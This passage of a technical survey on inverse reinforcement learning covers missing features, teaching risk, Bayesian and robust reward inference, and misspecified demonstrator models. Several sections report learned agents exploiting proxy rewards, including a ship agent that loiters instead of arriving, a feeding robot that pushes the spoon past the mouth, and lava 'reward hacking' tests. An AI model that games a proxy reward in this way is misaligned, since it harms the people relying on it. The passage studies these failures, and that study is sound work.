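A square is never negative, so in this world harder optimisation never raises the true cost, whatever the correlation and the true weights. A neglected feature can therefore drift in the wrong direction without causing harm overall. With ρ = −0.6 and λ = 10, for example, f₁ falls to −4 and f₂ rises to +2.4. That puts f₂ six times as far from its usual level as under the demonstrator, and in the wrong direction, but the true cost is −1.6, lower than the demonstrator's −0.8.

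The result depends on fitting the weight to demonstrations from the same world. The fitted weight already reflects the direct benefit of lowering f₁ minus the side effect on f₂. If the side effect is larger, as it is when w₂ = 2, the fitted weight is negative and the learner correctly pushes f₁ up. Setting the weight on f₁ to +1 by hand would raise the true cost to 0.2.

### Illustration: a curved trade-off

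In the Gaussian world, the tenth unit of improvement in f₁ worsens f₂ as much as the first. Few real tasks are like that. Suppose, in another invented example, that both features are positive and f₂ can never fall below 1/f₁. The true cost is f₁ + f₂ and the learned cost is f₁ alone. The starting behaviour, with f₁ = 3 and f₂ = 1, is wasteful because f₁ could fall to 1 without any change in f₂. Below that, each further reduction in f₁ moves the behaviour along the curve f₂ = 1/f₁.

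| f₁ (learned cost) | f₂ | True cost |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 4.25 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10.1 |

The first step halves the true cost and reaches the best possible behaviour. Every later step raises the true cost, and by f₁ = 0.25 it is higher than at the start. The learned cost falls throughout, so it cannot be used to detect the problem. On the curve, f₂ rises at a rate of 1/f₁² as f₁ falls. That rate is 1 at the best point, 4 when f₁ is 0.5, and 100 when f₁ is 0.1.

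Features in robotics are often defined with a kink. For example, closeness to the laptop is usually defined as zero until the hand comes within 0.3 metres. A planner can therefore shorten a wide detour without increasing this feature until the hand reaches that distance, after which each centimetre closer increases it.

The relation between the neglected feature and the one the learner uses can also change after the demonstrations. In the Gaussian world with true weights of 1 on f₁ and 2 on f₂, a correlation of +0.6 during the demonstrations leads the learner to put a weight of 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.2 on f₁. The extra 1.2 accounts for f₂'s average effect while that correlation holds. If the correlation is −0.6 where the robot later works, optimising with this weight lowers f₁ to −2.2 and raises f₂ to 1.32, for a true cost of 0.44. Doing nothing would give a true cost of 0, and optimising harder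 increases the true cost proportionally.

So if a cost is fitted by matching and the relation between the features is linear and stable, the only problem is lost benefit. Optimising the cost can do harm only if that relation is nonlinear or stops holding. A later section covers theorems from 2020 onwards that give more general conditions under which loss must occur.

### Two cases of harm after optimisation

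An experiment with real shipping data produced a rise and fall like the one in the curved example. In *Does Latent Context Help?*, Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2026) learned rewards from 3,186 voyages by cargo ships and tankers in the Canadian Arctic. One reward was a weighted sum of 20 features covering ice, weather, position relative to the goal and the ship itself. They froze this reward and trained an agent on it from scratch. The share of trips on which the agent reached its destination peaked at 38.5 percent, then fell to 17.5 percent with further training, compared with 8.9 percent for an agent moving at random.

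The agent had learned that it could collect more reward by staying in high-reward areas than by arriving. The demonstrations given to the learner contained no such loitering, because every voyage ended at its goal. Distance to the goal was one of the features, so this is not a clear case of a missing feature, and nobody knows the captains' true reward. The form of the reward seems to have mattered, since a nonlinear reward learned from the same features got new agents to their destinations on about 59 percent of trips and held steady.

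The clearest evidence on broken correlations comes from a related method that learns rewards from comparisons between pairs of trajectories. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) simulated three robot tasks with known true rewards. They gave the learner about 52,000 comparisons and all the information it needed, then trained one agent on the learned reward and another on the true one.

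| Task | Test comparisons predicted correctly | Success rate with learned reward | Success rate with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, the person cares about the distance from the spoon to their mouth. Almost all the training trajectories approached the mouth from the front, where this distance and the signed difference in position rise and fall together. The learned reward used the signed difference, which keeps falling after the spoon has passed the mouth, so the trained robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head. Under the learned reward, this robot scored 277 and the one trained on the true reward scored 124, so a better optimiser would not have helped.

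The learned cost had high test accuracy despite being misspecified, because the test trajectories came from the same source as the training ones and had the same correlation. Optimising it then took the robot to places where the correlation does not hold.

Tien and colleagues also found that irrelevant features make this worse. In the reaching task, performance improved almost in proportion to the number of irrelevant inputs they removed, such as joint angles and speeds. A longer feature list is less likely to miss something the person cares about, but it also adds more irrelevant features that can receive weight in place of the relevant ones.

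### Teaching risk

In *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla examine how much a learner with an incomplete list of features could lose in the worst case. They suppose that the true reward is w*·φ(s), with k features and a weight vector w* of unit length. The learner receives Aφ(s) instead of φ(s), where the matrix A represents its partial view. In the simplest case, A deletes some features and keeps the rest. It can also mix features, as when a sensor responds to two things at once.

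Some changes in the feature totals are invisible through A. They are the vectors v with Av = 0, which form the *kernel* of A. If closeness to the laptop is missing, the kernel consists of all changes in closeness alone. The *teaching risk* is the largest true reward that an invisible change of length 1 can carry:

ρ(A; w*) = max of w*·v, over all v with Av = 0 and ‖v‖ ≤ 1

This ρ is unrelated to the correlation above. The maximum equals the length of the part of w* that lies in the kernel, which is the part of the person's preferences that the learner's features do not capture. It ranges from 0 to 1. In the cup example, the true weights are 1, 2 and 1, which become about 0.41, 0.82 and 0.41 when scaled to length 1. A learner without closeness has a teaching risk of 0.41, and one without tilt has a risk of 0.82.

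Suppose the learner's policy matches the teacher's feature totals, as seen through A, to within ε. Haug and colleagues prove that the difference in true reward between the two policies is at most

ε/σ(A) + ρ(A; w*) · D

Here σ(A) is the smallest factor by which A scales any change at right angles to the kernel, and D is the largest distance between the feature totals of any two policies. The first term shrinks as the learner matches more closely, but the second does not shrink however many demonstrations the learner gets. Like the residual bound for feature matching, the bound limits the loss, but it depends on which features are missing and how much they matter.

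The bound can be far higher than the actual loss. For the three routes across the table, D is about 6.7, so the bound on the loss for a learner without the closeness feature is about 6.7 units of cost, though the routes differ in cost by at most 3 units. The actual loss from exact matching is zero, because only one mixture of these routes has the demonstrator's path length and tilt.

The bound is loose because teaching risk does not depend on how the features are correlated. In the Gaussian illustration with equal weights, teaching risk is 0.71 at every correlation, but the gap in f₂ falls from 1 when the features are uncorrelated to 0.19 when their correlation is 0.9. Teaching risk measures how much the missing features matter to the person. The environment determines how far those features can drift while the visible totals stay fixed, and it enters the bound only through D.

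A second result is that if the teaching risk is above zero, a teacher who follows the truly optimal policy looks suboptimal under every reward the learner can express. This helps explain why the learner in Bobu and colleagues' experiment with the cup and the person's body mistook a perfectly computed movement for a nearly random one. The proof assumes that the set of achievable feature totals has a smooth boundary. With only three routes, the set has corners, and a false reward such as a preference for long paths can still make the true optimum look best.

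### Five cells in a row

Haug and colleagues illustrate the worst case with a row of five cells. Before scaling, the cells' rewards from left to right are −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. An agent starts in a random cell and must move one cell left or right at every step. The learner can detect only whether the agent is in the central cell.

The central cell has a reward of 0, so the learner sees nothing the person cares about, and the teaching risk is 1, the maximum. The best policy goes right and then alternates between the last two cells, where it earns an average of 0.75 per step. The mirror-image policy goes left and alternates between the first two cells, where it earns an average of −0.75. Both policies have the same total for the central cell, so a learner that matches this total perfectly may end up with either policy. This indifference arises without any hard optimisation.

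The teacher can limit the damage by demonstrating a worse policy. Suppose the teacher goes to the centre and alternates between it and the cell to its right, earning 0.25 per step. Among deterministic policies, the only other one with the same central total alternates between the centre and the cell to its left, earning −0.25 per step. The learner can then no longer end up with −0.75, but it also loses the chance of 0.75. To do this on purpose, a teacher would have to know about the feature the learner neglects.

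### Adding the features that matter most

Telling the learner about a new feature adds a row to A, which shrinks the kernel. Haug and colleagues proposed adding, in each round, the available feature that lowers the teaching risk most. The teacher must know the true weights to find it. Haug and colleagues excluded the trivial solution of teaching w* itself as a feature because they expected the choice to be limited by the available sensors or by what a human learner can understand.

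They first checked whether teaching risk predicts performance, using a 20-by-20 grid with 100 features and learners with random partial views. As the risk fell, the learners' results varied less. But many learners did well even at fairly high risk, and the researchers call their bound overly conservative. Learners also coped better when future rewards counted for more, because an agent that can wait for rewards needs to know the location of only one good region, even a distant one.

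They then compared three ways of choosing among 70 candidate features, averaging the results over 100 random grids. Choosing features to lower the teaching risk worked much better than choosing at random. It did slightly worse than simulating the learner with every candidate and keeping the best, but that method is very slow and requires knowing how the learner learns. On smaller grids with a few very good cells and a few bad obstacles, the feature with the largest effect on risk was usually one of those cells. In all these artificial grids, every cell belongs to exactly one feature, so the results may not carry over to overlapping features such as path length and closeness to a laptop.

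### Recent tests with omitted or mismatched features

Three tests from 2025 and 2026 report mostly mild effects when the features are wrong. None measures how optimising the learned cost affects the omitted feature.

In *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025) infer payoffs from the behaviour of two players in a competitive game. In one test, the true payoffs depended on five features and the learner had four. Two measures of error fell as the number of observations grew, which the researchers took as a sign of robustness.

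One of the error measures compares the direction of the learned weights with that of the best possible fit using the same four features. Because that fit also omits the fifth feature, the error can fall to zero even if the fifth feature is important. A falling error shows only that the learner is approaching the best four-feature fit.

The other measure compares the players' predicted behaviour with their true behaviour, which is a fairer test, but the game was easy to predict. Each player had ten actions and chose fairly randomly. By a rough calculation from the published settings, a model that gave every action the same probability would be off by only about 6 percentage points on this measure. A small error is therefore weak evidence that the missing feature didn't matter. The test also used only one game, in which the relation between the features could not change.

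Kusaka, Kudo and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower*, study a leader who sets up an environment for a follower with unknown preferences. In their example, the leader chooses the insulation and airflow of a simulated building, and the follower runs the heating and cooling. The follower's true reward included interactions between the temperatures of different zones, which the learner's features left out. The leader's return was between −128.4 and −129.5, practically the same as the −129.6 with the right features. In another run, they fixed three weights at 1 when the true values were 8, 3 and 8, and the return was −129.9.

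However, these are the leader's scores, and the missing terms matter to the follower. The follower still acts on its true reward. The leader uses the learned reward to predict how the follower will respond to changes in the building, so a planner that neglects the interactions is never in control during the test. The three underweighted features also varied least in the data, so errors in their weights should do the least damage.

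Vaidheeswaran and colleagues removed all nine features that describe the ship from their Arctic data. They scored each model by the average log-probability it gave to a ship's actual next move, where values closer to zero are better. Without the ship features, their nonlinear model improved slightly, from −1.492 to −1.447, so these features were apparently of little use for predicting direction. The linear model worsened from −1.757 to −1.896, about the level of random guessing.

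The researchers warn against reading much into the linear model's fall. They offer a proof that a linear reward cannot use ship features, because these stay constant during a voyage and add the same amount to the value of every action. The proof works if every voyage lasts equally long. In their model, though, rewards stop once the ship reaches its goal, so a constant reward per step changes the value of arriving sooner. Ship features can then add different amounts to different actions, and may have helped the linear model.

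## 2007 to 2026: keeping several candidate cost functions instead of one

If the laptop stands in a far corner during every session, the sessions provide no evidence about how much weight the cost function should give it. A learner that must return a single cost function still has to assign a weight, and the planner then treats that weight like the well-supported ones on path length and tilt. A learner can instead keep many candidate cost functions and give each a probability, so that the planner can take into account where they differ.

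### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a *prior*, P(R), which is the probability of each reward function R before anyone demonstrates anything. They then use the demonstrations D to update it. The result is the *posterior*:

P(R | D) ∝ P(R) · ∏ [exp(βQ*(s, a; R)) / Σ_b exp(βQ*(s, b; R))]

The product runs over every demonstrated step, in which the person took action a in state s, and the sum runs over all actions b available in s. Q*(s, a; R) is the expected total reward for taking action a in state s and then acting optimally. The formula applies the usual exponential demonstrator model to single actions instead of whole trajectories. The posterior rarely has a simple form, so a program draws a few thousand sample reward functions from it.

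Suppose that, after the sessions with the laptop in the corner, the learner has no remaining uncertainty about the weights for path length (1) and tilt (2). For the laptop weight, it assigns a probability of 80 percent to 0 and 20 percent to 2. Someone then moves the laptop to the middle of the table.

| Route | Cost if laptop weight is 0 | Cost if laptop weight is 2 | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
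| Straight past the laptop | 12 | 24 | 14.4 |
| Wide detour | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Tight detour with a sharp turn | 18 | 18 | 18 |

Ramachandran and Amir proved that the policy with the lowest expected loss over the posterior is the best policy for the average reward, because the value of a fixed policy is linear in the reward. Here the average laptop weight is 0.4, so the arm goes straight past the laptop, as it would if the learner were certain that the weight was 0.4. Keeping a distribution therefore changes the arm's behaviour only if the planner is also risk-averse or the learner uses its uncertainty to request more information.

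### A stated reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applied the same reasoning to rewards that engineers write by hand. An engineer writes a reward with certain environments in mind and checks that the robot behaves well there. This reward is a *proxy*, an objective that the robot optimises in place of the true one. The paper assumes only that the proxy leads to good behaviour in those environments.

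Let w̃ be the stated weights and w the true ones, and let φ̃ be the robot's feature totals when it optimises w̃ in the training environment. The likelihood of the stated weights is

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β w·φ̃)

An engineer is therefore more likely to state weights that lead to behaviour with a high true reward, and β measures how good the engineer is at this. Bayes' theorem gives the posterior over true weights:

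P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w·φ) over every reward the engineer could have stated, where φ is the vector of feature totals that reward would have produced.

Suppose the training environment has dirt and grass but no lava. The lava total is zero whatever reward the engineer states, so the lava weight is multiplied by zero both in the numerator and in every term of Z(w). The stated reward thus provides no information about the lava weight. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for the lava weight is the same as the prior, even if the engineer set that weight to zero in the stated reward.

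A similar argument applies to borrowed weight. If two features always have equal totals in training, only the sum of their weights affects the reward there. The stated reward therefore gives no information about how to divide that sum between them, and the posterior keeps every division the prior allowed.

Computing Z(w) takes a lot of computation, because it requires solving a separate planning problem for every reward the engineer could have stated. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One samples a limited number of possible rewards. The other runs maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning as if the robot had seen β demonstrations with feature totals φ̃.

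### Tests with unexpected lava

They tested the method on grid maps. The training map was 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the test maps were 66.5 percent dirt, 28.5 percent grass and 5 percent lava. The main measure was the share of runs in which the robot entered lava on its way to a target.

In the side-effect test, the robot had a feature for each kind of terrain, including lava. In the reward-hacking test, it had six features, three from each of two sensors. The sensors' readings matched throughout training, but on the test maps one sensor read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. A robot that takes the stated reward literally may head for lava if it is closer than the real target. A robot using inverse reward design and a cautious planner went to the cell that both sensors read as the target. In both tests, this robot did substantially better than the literal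 one.

In a harder version, cells had no terrain features, only 50 numbers drawn from a distribution that depended on the cell's terrain. The engineer wanted a reward of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and forgot about lava. When the engineer fitted a linear reward to 1,000 example cells, the results resembled those of the simpler tests. Every method did worse when the engineer instead trained a classifier to label cells as dirt, grass or target and rewarded the labels, partly because the classifier could label a lava cell as a target.

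Lava was the only unfamiliar terrain in these tests, and it was always bad, so a robot that refused to enter anything new would have had a perfect score. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would also avoid "a giant pot of gold". The 50 numbers also contained enough information to tell lava from grass, so even the harder version tests an under-demonstrated feature. It doesn't show what happens if the robot's inputs contain no information about the lava.

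### Planning for the worst candidate

The cautious planner in these tests takes a set of sample weights from the posterior and picks the trajectory whose lowest reward across those samples is highest. In the table above, the straight route could have a cost of 24 and the wide detour never has a cost above 15, so the arm takes the detour. Such a planner tends to avoid unfamiliar terrain because some samples always give it a very negative weight, while a path around the terrain has the same reward whatever that weight is.

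Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared two versions of this rule. One finds the worst sample for the whole trajectory, and the other finds the worst sample at each time step. The second is more pessimistic, since it can combine the worst parts of different samples, but it was also much more reliable. They think this is because the whole-trajectory version needs a single sample that is pessimistic about every kind of terrain, and a limited set of samples may not include one.

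A cautious planner also needs a reference point, because a reward only has meaning in comparison with other rewards. Suppose the planner in the cup example measures every cost relative to the straight route, which then has a cost of 0 under both candidates. The wide detour's relative cost is +3 if the laptop weight is 0 and −9 if it is 2. Its worst case is therefore 3, so the planner now picks the straight route, even though neither the candidates nor their probabilities have changed.

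Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points:

- **The initial state.** Staying put scores zero under every candidate, so a very uncertain robot tends not to move.
- **The feature totals from training.** An uncertain robot tries to reproduce the behaviour that the stated reward led to in training.
- **All possible trajectories.** The planner subtracts log Σ exp(w·φ), summed over trajectories, so it looks for a path that compares well with the alternatives under every candidate.

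The training totals worked best, which the researchers attribute to the similarity between the training and test maps. These totals also contain no lava, so the unknown lava weight doesn't affect the comparison when a path avoids lava. If the reference trajectory had crossed lava, avoiding it would have looked risky too.

### The price of caution

In the cup example, there is an 80 percent chance that the wide detour wastes three units of cost. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, object that planning only for bad outcomes can lead to absurd behaviour, such as a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy highway. Their method, BROIL, maximises a compromise:

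λ · (average return) + (1 − λ) · (conditional value at risk)

A policy's *return* is its expected total reward. Its *conditional value at risk* is its average return over the worst few percent of candidates, such as the worst 5 percent. With λ = 1 the planner uses the average reward, and with λ = 0 it considers only the bad tail. In the cup example, the worst 10 percent of the probability is all on a laptop weight of 2. The straight route therefore has a cost of 14.4λ + 24(1 − λ), and the arm takes it only if λ is above about 0.94.

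Brown and colleagues write this as a linear program, which an ordinary laptop can solve for thousands of states in a few hundred seconds. In one test, a factory had to decide when to replace the parts of an ageing machine. Leaving an old machine alone usually cost little but occasionally cost a great deal. The planner never replaced anything with λ = 1, while with λ = 0 it sometimes replaced parts in the second and third of four stages and always did in the last. Values in between slightly lowered the average return but made large losses much less likely.

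The reference point also mattered in a second test, where a single demonstration crossed only white cells and so left the cost of red cells unclear. The most cautious planner took a shortcut through a red cell, because some candidates gave white cells a high cost as well. When Brown and colleagues measured returns relative to the demonstrator's, this planner avoided red cells completely.

*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extended the approach to larger problems. Given ambiguous preferences between demonstrations as input, it reports a score of 8.4 on the simulated task TrashBot, compared with 1.6 for an earlier Bayesian method.

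*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent estimate of how much return is lost by acting cautiously. Its method, QVIRL, is the first Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning method to train from raw pixels. QVIRL estimates the Q* values directly and derives rewards from them, which avoids solving a planning problem for each candidate reward function. The paper compares it with ValueWalk, a slower sampling method, on 100 random grids of 64 cells, using five demonstrations of five steps each. The cautious policies maximise the average return over the worst 10 percent of candidate reward functions. In the table, 0 is the true return of a random policy and 100 is that of the best policy.

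| Policy | True return | Average over candidates | Worst 10 percent of candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, average reward | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, cautious | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, average reward | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, cautious | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| Truly optimal policy | 100.0 | 64.0 | −4.1 |

With QVIRL, caution lowered average performance over the candidates by about 17 points and improved the worst cases by less than one point, well within the margin of error. With ValueWalk, it lowered the average by about 4 points and improved the worst cases by about 2. Caution relies on the unlikely, bad candidates, and Bajgar and colleagues suggest that QVIRL estimates that part of the posterior less accurately.

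The last row shows why no cautious planner would choose the truly optimal policy. The demonstrations covered at most 25 of the 64 cells, and the optimal policy does not avoid the other cells. Many candidates give those cells negative rewards, so the policy scores poorly on average and very badly in the worst cases.

### Choosing the candidates

If there is no evidence about a feature, the prior determines how the planner treats it. Even a uniform prior favours some policies over others, as Lazzati and Metelli (2025) show in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*. In the cup example, if the laptop weight is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, the wide detour has a 75 percent chance of being best. If the range is 0 to 1, the chance is 50 percent. For demonstrators who act optimally, Lazzati and Metelli propose a prior that makes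 every deterministic policy equally likely to be the best one. They then plan with the average of the compatible rewards, so the spread of those rewards again has no effect on the plan.

Another approach keeps the whole set of rewards that Ng and Russell described, now called the *feasible reward set*, without assigning probabilities to them. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024), Poiani, Curti and colleagues shrink this set by adding demonstrators known to be worse than the best one by at most a stated amount. The additional demonstrators help most if they behave very differently from the best one but perform nearly as well.

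For example, if the path-length weight is 1, a perfect demonstration of the wide detour shows only that the laptop weight, w, is at least 0.5. Suppose a second person goes straight past the laptop, and the learner knows that the cost of this route is at most 4 higher than that of the best route. The straight route's cost is 6w − 3 higher than the wide detour's, so w can be at most 7/6, or about 1.17, which rules out a weight of 600.

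Poiani and colleagues still need one optimal demonstrator. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) remove this requirement in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*. They bound how suboptimal each demonstrator may be and keep only the rewards that satisfy all the bounds, so adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set. If the demonstrators together cover enough different situations, the truly optimal behavior can be close to optimal under the remaining rewards, even if no single demonstrator is good.

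They tested this on a grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one. The error was how far the truly optimal policy scored below the best policy under the learned reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the error fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With maximum-entropy learning, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method gives high rewards to common behaviour, and most demonstrators ignored most of the portals. In a test with a language model and five arithmetic tools, the learned scores favoured a correct answer over a nearly correct one 70 percent of the time on average, compared with 32 percent for maximum entropy.

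These results depend on correct bounds. In the cup example, if the bound put the straight route's cost at no more than 2 above the best route's, the learner would limit the laptop weight to at most 0.83 and rule out the true value of 1. Kim and colleagues note that the bounds may be unknown in practice, and suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them gradually.

### When no candidate is right

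All these methods hedge across a set of candidate cost functions that somebody chose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that their method cannot be expected to work unless the prior gives some weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward. For example, if the robot saw terrain only as red, green and blue values, there might be no weighted sum of the three that penalised lava and little else.

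Keeping a broader set of candidate cost functions helps to some extent. When two possibly wrong sources disagree, *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) recommends a posterior that includes all the trade-offs between them. But a feature missing from both sources will still be missing from the posterior.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, tested what happens when the candidates lack such a feature. Their method optimises for the worst reward that has a given correlation with the stated one, measured on the behaviour of a reference policy. One version considers any reward with that correlation, while the other considers only weighted sums of known features. The feature-based version did best when the worst-case reward used those features. In a pandemic simulation, however, the true reward also included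 a political cost that was missing from the stated reward. When Liu and colleagues evaluated the policies with the features of the true reward, the feature-based version did worse and the general version's results hardly changed. The general version gets this protection by penalising departures from the reference policy, which also discourages useful ones.

Wrong assumptions about the person can also rule out the true reward or make it seem unlikely. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that an arbitrarily small error in the demonstrator model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes a robot that is wrong about which options the person had. The person picks the better of two poor trajectories, but it is the worst of the options the robot thinks were available. The robot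 treats the choice as evidence that the trajectory is good and updates its beliefs directly away from the true reward.

When the feature list omits the laptop, more data can make the learner more confident in a wrong cost function. If the prior allows negative weights, the posterior concentrates on the false preference for long paths as demonstrations accumulate. The candidate cost functions that remain probable then barely disagree, so a planner that relies on their disagreement to decide when to be cautious has almost none to use. Testing whether any candidate fits the demonstrations would not reveal the error here, because one fits perfectly, but such tests can catch a missing feature when the fit is less exact.

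## 2017 to 2026: errors from a wrong model of the demonstrator

A learner with a complete feature list can still infer the wrong weights if its model of the demonstrator is wrong. This can happen even when the learner predicts the demonstrator's behaviour very well.

### Good predictions, wrong values

In 2017, Steinhardt and Evans described how choosing the model that best predicts a person's actions can mean choosing one that is wrong about what the person wants. Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks will predict the right action on 99 of the 100 days. A model that includes the goal could get all 100 right, but a small error in how it represents the link between the task and the goal could leave it with fewer than 99.

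Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that the true account should also predict finer details, such as which chapters a student rereads before an exam. They find it reasonable but not reassuring, because in language modelling at the time, models that treated a sentence as a chain of words predicted text better than models built on linguists' grammatical trees.

They also simulated a procrastinator, Alice, who has nine days to write a paper. Working on it gives her a reward of −1, and finishing it gives her a reward R, which the learner has to infer, minus a tiny penalty for each day of delay. A perfectly rational person would write the paper on the first day or never, but Alice writes it on the last day. After six days, a learner that modelled her as a noisy optimiser assigned a very high probability to R being below 1, meaning the paper wasn't worth the effort to her. When she finally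 wrote it, the learner attributed all her behaviour to noise, and its estimate of R returned roughly to its starting point.

A second learner allowed for Alice giving too much weight to the immediate future, and it never assigned a high probability to her not caring. It did better because its designers had specified this mistake in advance. Ideally, a learner would also infer people's mistakes from their behaviour.

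### Why behaviour alone cannot separate preferences from mistakes

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proved that an irrational person's reward function cannot be inferred from their behaviour without further assumptions. The paper uses *planner* to mean whatever turns a person's reward function into behaviour, including their biases. It supposes that an observer already knows the person's policy perfectly, and asks which pairs of planner and reward could have produced it.

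Any reward could have. For every reward there is a planner that leads to the observed policy, namely the one that produces this policy whatever the reward is. If a person always takes the wide detour around the laptop, for example, at least three explanations fit:

- The person dislikes long paths, tilting and being near the laptop, and plans well.
- The person likes all three and always picks the worst available route.
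- The person has no preferences and takes the detour out of habit.

Watching a perfect planner in more environments can narrow down the reward. It need not help when the person's way of planning is unknown, because someone with the opposite reward who always chooses the worst option by that reward would behave the same way in every environment. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever policy a robot follows, some reward that fits the person's behaviour makes the robot's loss at least half of the largest possible loss.

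A learner that prefers simple explanations still cannot rule out the second and third, even if they seem far-fetched. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the planner and the reward. A short extra program can compute the policy from any such pair by running the planner on the reward, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself. The habit explanation consists of the policy plus a few lines of code, so it is about as simple as an explanation can be. The perverse explanation is the sensible one with two minus signs added, so the two are about equally simple, and a preference for simplicity cannot distinguish a person's reward from its exact opposite.

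They also argue, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the habit one. The sensible explanation has to record the strength of each of the person's biases, and people disagree about what counts as a bias. Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is a single symbol. Their proofs assume a language that can express a few basic operations briefly, which seems a mild assumption.

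The result rules out learning preferences without any assumptions about the demonstrator, but modest assumptions might be enough, as Armstrong and Mindermann hope. People often agree about what someone else prefers, so they must share some assumptions of this kind. The practical question is how accurate the assumptions need to be.

### What it means to tolerate an error

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made this question precise. Let f be the demonstrator model that the learner assumes and g the way the person really behaves. Each takes a reward function and returns a policy. If the true reward is R*, the learner observes the policy g(R*) and returns some reward R̂ that explains it under the assumed model:

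f(R̂) = g(R*)

The model f is *robust* to the error g if every reward R̂ that the learner could infer using f is close enough to the true reward R*. Skalse and Abate also require that f gives close enough rewards when f is correct, and that the person never behaves in a way that f rules out. They assume the learner knows the person's policy exactly, so more data would not help.

They use two standards for "close enough". The weaker one requires R̂ and R* to have the same optimal policies, and the stronger one requires them to rank all policies in the same order. The full ranking matters if the robot may later have to choose between two suboptimal policies.

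They then examined three common models. In the optimality model, the person maximises reward perfectly. The noisy-choice model is the exponential one used in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. In the maximum-causal-entropy model, the corrected form of Ziebart's method, the person maximises reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably.

| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
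|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None |
| Noisy choice | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | A wrong noise level β only |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but with no simple description | A wrong weight on the bonus only |

A wrong noise level is harmless because it only rescales the learned weights, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

Under the weaker standard, the noisy-choice model tolerates almost any pattern of errors, as long as the best action remains the person's most common one. A person who misjudges depth and usually brings the cup too close to the laptop does not meet this condition, because their most common action is a mistake.

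### A discount rate that is wrong by 0.01

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount rate or a wrong transition model (the probabilities of where each action leads). Skalse and Abate had already proved this in 2023, but only for the requirement that the optimal policies match exactly. They expected a nearly correct discount rate to give nearly correct results.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance is 0 if the rewards rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. If the discount rate is wrong by any amount, inverse reinforcement learning cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the learned reward and the true one. This holds for any model of the demonstrator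 that assumes ordinary discounting, in any environment where actions make a difference.

Their three-state example shows why. A person can go from the start to the end directly or through a middle state. Suppose the true reward is 1 for the direct step and 0 for the others, the person's discount factor is 0.95, and the learner assumes 0.94. The value of the indirect route is its first reward plus the discount factor times its second.

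| Reward function | Start to middle | Middle to end | Start to end | Indirect route at 0.94 | Indirect route at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Learned | −188 | 200 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

With β = 1, the person takes the direct route 73 percent of the time. Under the learner's assumption, both rewards predict this percentage, so the person's choices give no basis for selecting the true one. But if a robot later plans with the learned reward and the correct discount factor of 0.95, it will take the indirect route, which is worth 2 instead of 0 under the learned reward.

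A wrong transition model leads to similar errors. Imagine a slippery grid on which an attempt to move right takes the agent right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability, and the other directions work the same way. In Skalse and Abate's example, two rewards are identical on this grid and opposite on a firm one. These numbers have that property:

| Actual movement | Reward A | Reward B |
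|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
| Straight left | −1 | 1 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

On the slippery grid, trying to go right earns 1 on average under either reward, trying to go left earns −1, and trying to go up or down earns 0. A person who believes the grid is slippery will behave the same way under both rewards. On a firm grid, going right is better under reward A, and going left is better under reward B. Smaller errors can also matter. A reward of 100 for one outcome and −100 for another averages 0 if both are equally likely, but 2 if the first has a probability of 51 percent.

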